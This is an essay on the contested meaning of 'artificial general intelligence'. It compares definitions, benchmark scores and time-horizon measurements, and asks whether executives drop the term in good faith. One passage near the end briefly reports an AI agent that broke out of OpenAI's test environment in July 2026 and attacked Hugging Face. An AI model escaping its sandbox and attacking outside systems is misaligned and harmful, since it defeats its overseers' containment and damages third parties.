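Gubrud's 1997 article used "artificial general intelligence" for AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation (Goldman). Hardly anyone noticed the article. A few years later Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, suggested the same term as the title of a book that Goertzel was preparing. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), the group had already tried "Real AI" and "Synthetic Intelligence", and around 2005 Gubrud, a stranger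 to them, said in an online discussion that he had used the term first.

The book came out in 2007 with its own definition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes that definition, which required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" and an ability to learn to solve unfamiliar problems. Peter Voss, another member of the group, had a simpler standard. Goldman reports that he meant a system that could learn to reliably do any mental task a competent person could. So Gubrud's definition focused on usefulness in factories and armies, the book's on self-understanding and learning, and Voss's on tasks. OpenAI's Charter added paid work in 2018.

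In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers tried to replace the single threshold for AGI with a series of levels. They graded a system's performance as "emerging", "competent", "expert", "virtuoso" or "superhuman", and separately graded whether it performs that well on narrow or general tasks. "Competent" means performing at least as well as the median skilled adult. According to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which reproduces the levels, no system had then reached Competent AGI.

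Burnell and 12 co-authors, Legg among them, proposed a more detailed method in March 2026. They list ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Researchers would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then record what percentage of the people the system beat on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each. The paper illustrates the method with three hypothetical systems but does not score any real ones.

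*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten abilities, using tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. Each ability counts for 10%, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

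That zero shows a weakness in the scoring. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) doubts that a system that cannot retain anything between sessions can count as generally intelligent, whatever its other scores. With full marks on the other nine abilities, such a system would score 90%. A reader who saw only the total would think it was close to general intelligence, but an employer would have to explain the job to it again each session.

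### Five answers about one model

GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted Brockman's "AGI era", is a good case for comparing the definitions.

| Whose definition | What it measures | Is GPT-6 Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | Range of tasks, however well done | Yes, and so were much earlier models |
| ARC Prize | How efficiently a system learns new skills | Better than most people on one test, under one of two set-ups |
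| OpenAI's Charter | Performance at paid work | Nobody has shown it |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | Probably not, because of memory |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten faculties, compared with a sample of adults | Unknown, because several of the tests don't exist |

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system in unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency.

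Astra's score on the same test depended heavily on the software around the model. OpenAI's 98.6% came from a set-up that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. In the foundation's standard set-up, where the model keeps only the notes it writes down, Astra scored 62.7%. The foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the test under the standard conditions, so by that criterion Astra fell well short.

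"Efficiently" is ambiguous too, because Astra took few actions but cost a lot to run. The foundation paid its human players about $13 a game, while the cheapest run of Astra cost more than $17,000. That amount would have paid people to play about 1,350 games, far more than the test contains.

Judging whether a system meets the Charter's definition requires evidence about paid work, and there is little of it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks. None of them, including the November update of Astra, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Epoch AI is small and its work is unusual, so this doesn't settle what Astra could do in an insurance office or a law firm. But OpenAI has not published a survey of the economy showing the opposite.

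Memory is the likely obstacle for Astra on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. Astra invents a compact notation for each ARC game, which impressed the testers, but Huxiu points out that it then throws the notation away and cannot build on it in later tasks. The method of Burnell and colleagues gives no answer yet, because they found large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and social cognition.

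More test results would not make these verdicts converge. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that the best-known definitions measure different quantities rather than giving competing estimates of the same one, much as a city's size can mean its population, area or income. He examined the common claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported it. Under the other main families of definitions, the claim was false, could not be decided on the available evidence, or had no yes-or-no answer.

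Altman is therefore right to complain that companies and individuals all use their own definitions, and he could have noticed this without any contractual or lobbying motive.

### Theorems and twelve-minute tasks

Even if everyone agreed on a definition, a yes-or-no answer would hide how uneven today's models are. In August 2026, Huxiu reports, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its model had solved ten open problems in mathematics, one of them dating from 1999. Very few people could have solved them. The company published 249 pages of manuscript, along with proofs that a computer can check step by step.

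The same company's figures for everyday research work look quite different. They use a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR finds out how long each task takes a human expert, records how often a model completes it, and fits a curve to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. That length, called the model's 50% time horizon, measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model runs.

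The horizon shrinks sharply when the user wants more reliability. *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (tdo, 2025), reports that GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours at 50% for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of early 2026. Huxiu pairs a 12-hour figure with 70 minutes at 80%.

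Most employers would want better than 80% reliability. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that must all succeed. At 80% per task, the job succeeds about one time in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), compared with nine times in ten at 99%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

Failures aren't random, so the arithmetic is a little too pessimistic. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A user who learned which tasks it could do reliably could give it those and keep the others. But that user would be working around the model's uneven abilities, and people hardly ever treat a colleague with general intelligence that way.

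METR's tasks are also tidier than real work, because they are self-contained and come with clear instructions and answers that a program can mark. OpenAI and Google have measured their models on work inside their own companies, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the results with an estimate extrapolated from benchmarks. The extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

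Naam's comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because it sets the best model of early September against whichever models the companies had measured. When he matched the models, the ratio for OpenAI fell to 33. He also answers critics who note that some of the tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the internal figures. Still, a company whose model can settle a 27-year-old mathematical question found that it could rely on its agents four times out of five only for tasks that take a researcher a few minutes.

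Much of this unevenness comes from the way companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and the training process rewards the attempts that work. That is easy when a program can check a proof or run some code, and hard when nobody will know for a year whether a decision was wise. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR, added tasks whose results are hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

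Huxiu gives a less academic example, a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave automatically, and lost $62,000 in four months.

If a system can prove theorems but can't run a shop, calling it "AGI" would mislead a shopkeeper, while calling it "not AGI" would mislead a mathematician. Both would be better off asking when a system will be able to do some particular thing, as Altman advised in a 2024 conversation with Lex Fridman.

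A threshold can be useful even when the quantity varies continuously. Doctors treat 38°C as a fever although nothing special happens to the body at that temperature. But temperature is one quantity, and doctors agree on how to measure it. AGI involves ten or more quantities that don't rise together, so anyone who draws a line must first decide how to combine them.

### Correcting earlier promises

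Executives may also have dropped the term because they had promised too much. At OpenAI, Sutskever used to lead colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!", and Altman had suggested that AGI might come in 2025. The company released GPT-5 in August of that year.

Goldman wrote that the model "landed with a thud". It brought modest improvements and a router that chooses which of several models should answer each question. Goertzel called it impressive but nowhere near AGI, because it lacked real understanding, continuous learning and grounding in experience. Goldman found executives at other companies who were glad to see talk of AGI fade. Daniel Saks, who runs the AI company Landbase, expected many specialised systems rather than one that knows everything. Christopher Symons, chief AI scientist at the health company Lirio, said the term had never been useful and drew resources away from practical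 applications. Both work for companies that sell specialised applications.

GPT-5 was disappointing mainly because people had expected more. Its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes was about a quarter longer than the previous best of 1 hour 50 minutes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside the big companies, had thought there were fairly good arguments for expecting much faster progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by that August. In Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he concluded that this had not happened, though horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024. He had no model to sell and no contract that depended on AGI, and he revised his expectations in the same month that Altman called the term not super useful. So an honest executive had a real event to react to.

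This explanation best fits Eric Schmidt's abrupt change of tone between April and August. It fits Altman less well, because disappointment with a model is a reason to say that AGI is further away. Altman instead said the term was no good, as he had already said long before GPT-5 came out.

Progress soon sped up again. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she called her software forecasts much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, up from about five for the model before it. The 12-hour estimate is rough, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart.

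Someone who toned down their forecasts in 2025 because of the evidence should have raised them in 2026, when progress was faster. Altman did so in interviews that summer, which is some evidence that he was sincere about timing. It neither supports nor weakens his complaint about the word, which he made both when progress was slow and when it was fast.

OpenAI has corrected itself openly on at least one subject. In October 2025 one of its vice presidents posted that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved mathematical problems. The mathematician who maintains the list of problems replied that the model had only found solutions already in the literature, and the post came down. Ten months later, when OpenAI again announced ten solutions, it attached proofs that anyone could check by computer.

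### The case against letting the word go

If AGI is an irrelevant marketing term, OpenAI did much of the marketing, raising billions of dollars and recruiting staff on the promise of AGI. Investors often back vague ambitions, and raising money for one is not deceptive in itself. But an executive who benefited from the term for ten years has little standing to complain that other people take it seriously.

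OpenAI and Microsoft also found the term clear enough to put in a contract. The technology journalist Steven Levy has argued that the AGI clause at least forced someone to define the threshold. The clause did produce a written definition, then a profit figure, and finally a panel of outside experts. All three had serious flaws, but no company has made a comparable effort since the clause ended.

The clause forced the companies to define the AGI threshold for legal purposes, but they published neither that definition nor the panel's criteria, and everyone else kept arguing without them. The clause may also have helped keep OpenAI from publishing its paper on levels of AI.

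Legislators often define contested terms by stating what a word means for the purposes of a particular law. Aguilera Briones recommends treating AGI in much the same way, and asking of each candidate definition who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies the result and who may change it. Whoever sets the definition decides when a company can say it has reached AGI, which can move share prices and trigger or delay regulation. An executive who says that nobody can define AGI leaves that decision to the next speaker, who at OpenAI's September briefing was Brockman.

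Critics of the companies have proposed a definition that is better than a slogan. Tegmark co-authored *A Definition of AGI* two months after he accused Altman of dodging regulation. Schmidt was also a co-author.

Steven Adler makes a more basic objection, that systems smarter than any human are dangerous whatever people call them. The agent that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face caused the same trouble whether or not its models counted as AGI. But Adler's argument implies that dropping the term does no harm in itself. It does harm when executives also stop saying how capable the systems are becoming and what their companies will do about it.

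### What do they offer in its place?

One possible test of good faith is whether a person who rejects the term AGI as too vague will replace it with something more precise that outsiders can measure, and say in advance what result would count. Failing the test doesn't prove dishonesty, since the person may believe that no single measure will do. But replacing one vague term with another is hard to reconcile with a sincere complaint about vagueness.

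| Replacement | Can outsiders measure it? | What result would count? |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth (Nadella) | Yes, from official statistics | Roughly 5% to 10% a year |
| Five levels (OpenAI) | No, OpenAI published no test | A short description of each level |
| Automated research (OpenAI) | Partly, from data OpenAI chooses to publish | Target dates, with no agreed test |
| Recursive self-improvement | Partly, if a company lets evaluators in | No agreed line |
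| Superintelligence (Altman, Zuckerberg) | No | None that anyone could apply |

Nadella's growth test is the easiest to defend, because governments publish growth figures and no AI company can adjust them. Growth is a poor measure of what AI can do, since it also depends on wars, interest rates and how fast businesses adopt the technology. The test also suited Microsoft, but a speaker can choose a convenient measure in good faith, and this one could have embarrassed Nadella if growth had taken off.

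OpenAI's five levels are less of a measurement than they appear to be. When the company showed them to staff in July 2024, it said it was on the first level and close to the second, which meant solving basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, noticed that AGI appeared nowhere on the scale. She could not tell whether it was level four, level five or some later level, and suspected that the ambiguity might be deliberate. Google DeepMind's scale at least specifies the group of people that a system has to match. OpenAI's top level is AI that can do the work of an organisation, but the scale does not specify which organisation or how well.

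OpenAI's targets for automated research are better because they have dates. In October 2025 Altman announced that the company aimed to have an AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028, and admitted that it might fail completely. "Intern" is no more exact than "AGI", but critics can hold him to a date. OpenAI has since published data on how its staff use coding agents, sorted into six phases of research with a framework from Epoch AI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents did more at most stages between January and August 2026, but seldom did high-level planning. OpenAI might have left that out if it only wanted to impress people. Naam, who used OpenAI's figures to argue that progress is slower than many forecasters think, praises the company for releasing them.

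Recursive self-improvement is harder to define. A company can measure how much AI speeds up its research, and a speed-up of two would mean making a year's progress in six months. But faster research isn't the same as AI improving itself with little human direction. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a piece for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson is still asking how to tell recursive self-improvement from routine development. ARC Prize is also working out how to test for it.

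Anthropic did let outsiders investigate. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Newsroom America reported the finding as a possible doubling of the pace of progress. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as Microsoft once had to trust OpenAI's board, though METR had no licence or revenue share that depended on the answer.

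Amodei's "powerful AI" is a somewhat better term than its science-fiction nickname suggests. He described what the system would do and, according to Huxiu, expected it between the end of 2026 and early 2027, so people will soon be able to compare his forecast with the models. They will still disagree about what counts as being smarter than a Nobel laureate.

Superintelligence fails the test because neither Zuckerberg nor Altman has defined it in a way that anyone could apply. All of Altman's objections to AGI apply more strongly to superintelligence, because researchers can at least give an AGI candidate and a sample of adults the same exam, while a system far beyond all people would have no human scores to be compared with. OpenAI partly recognised this in its November proposal for limits on superintelligence, which relies on a perplexity score and so wouldn't depend on the word.
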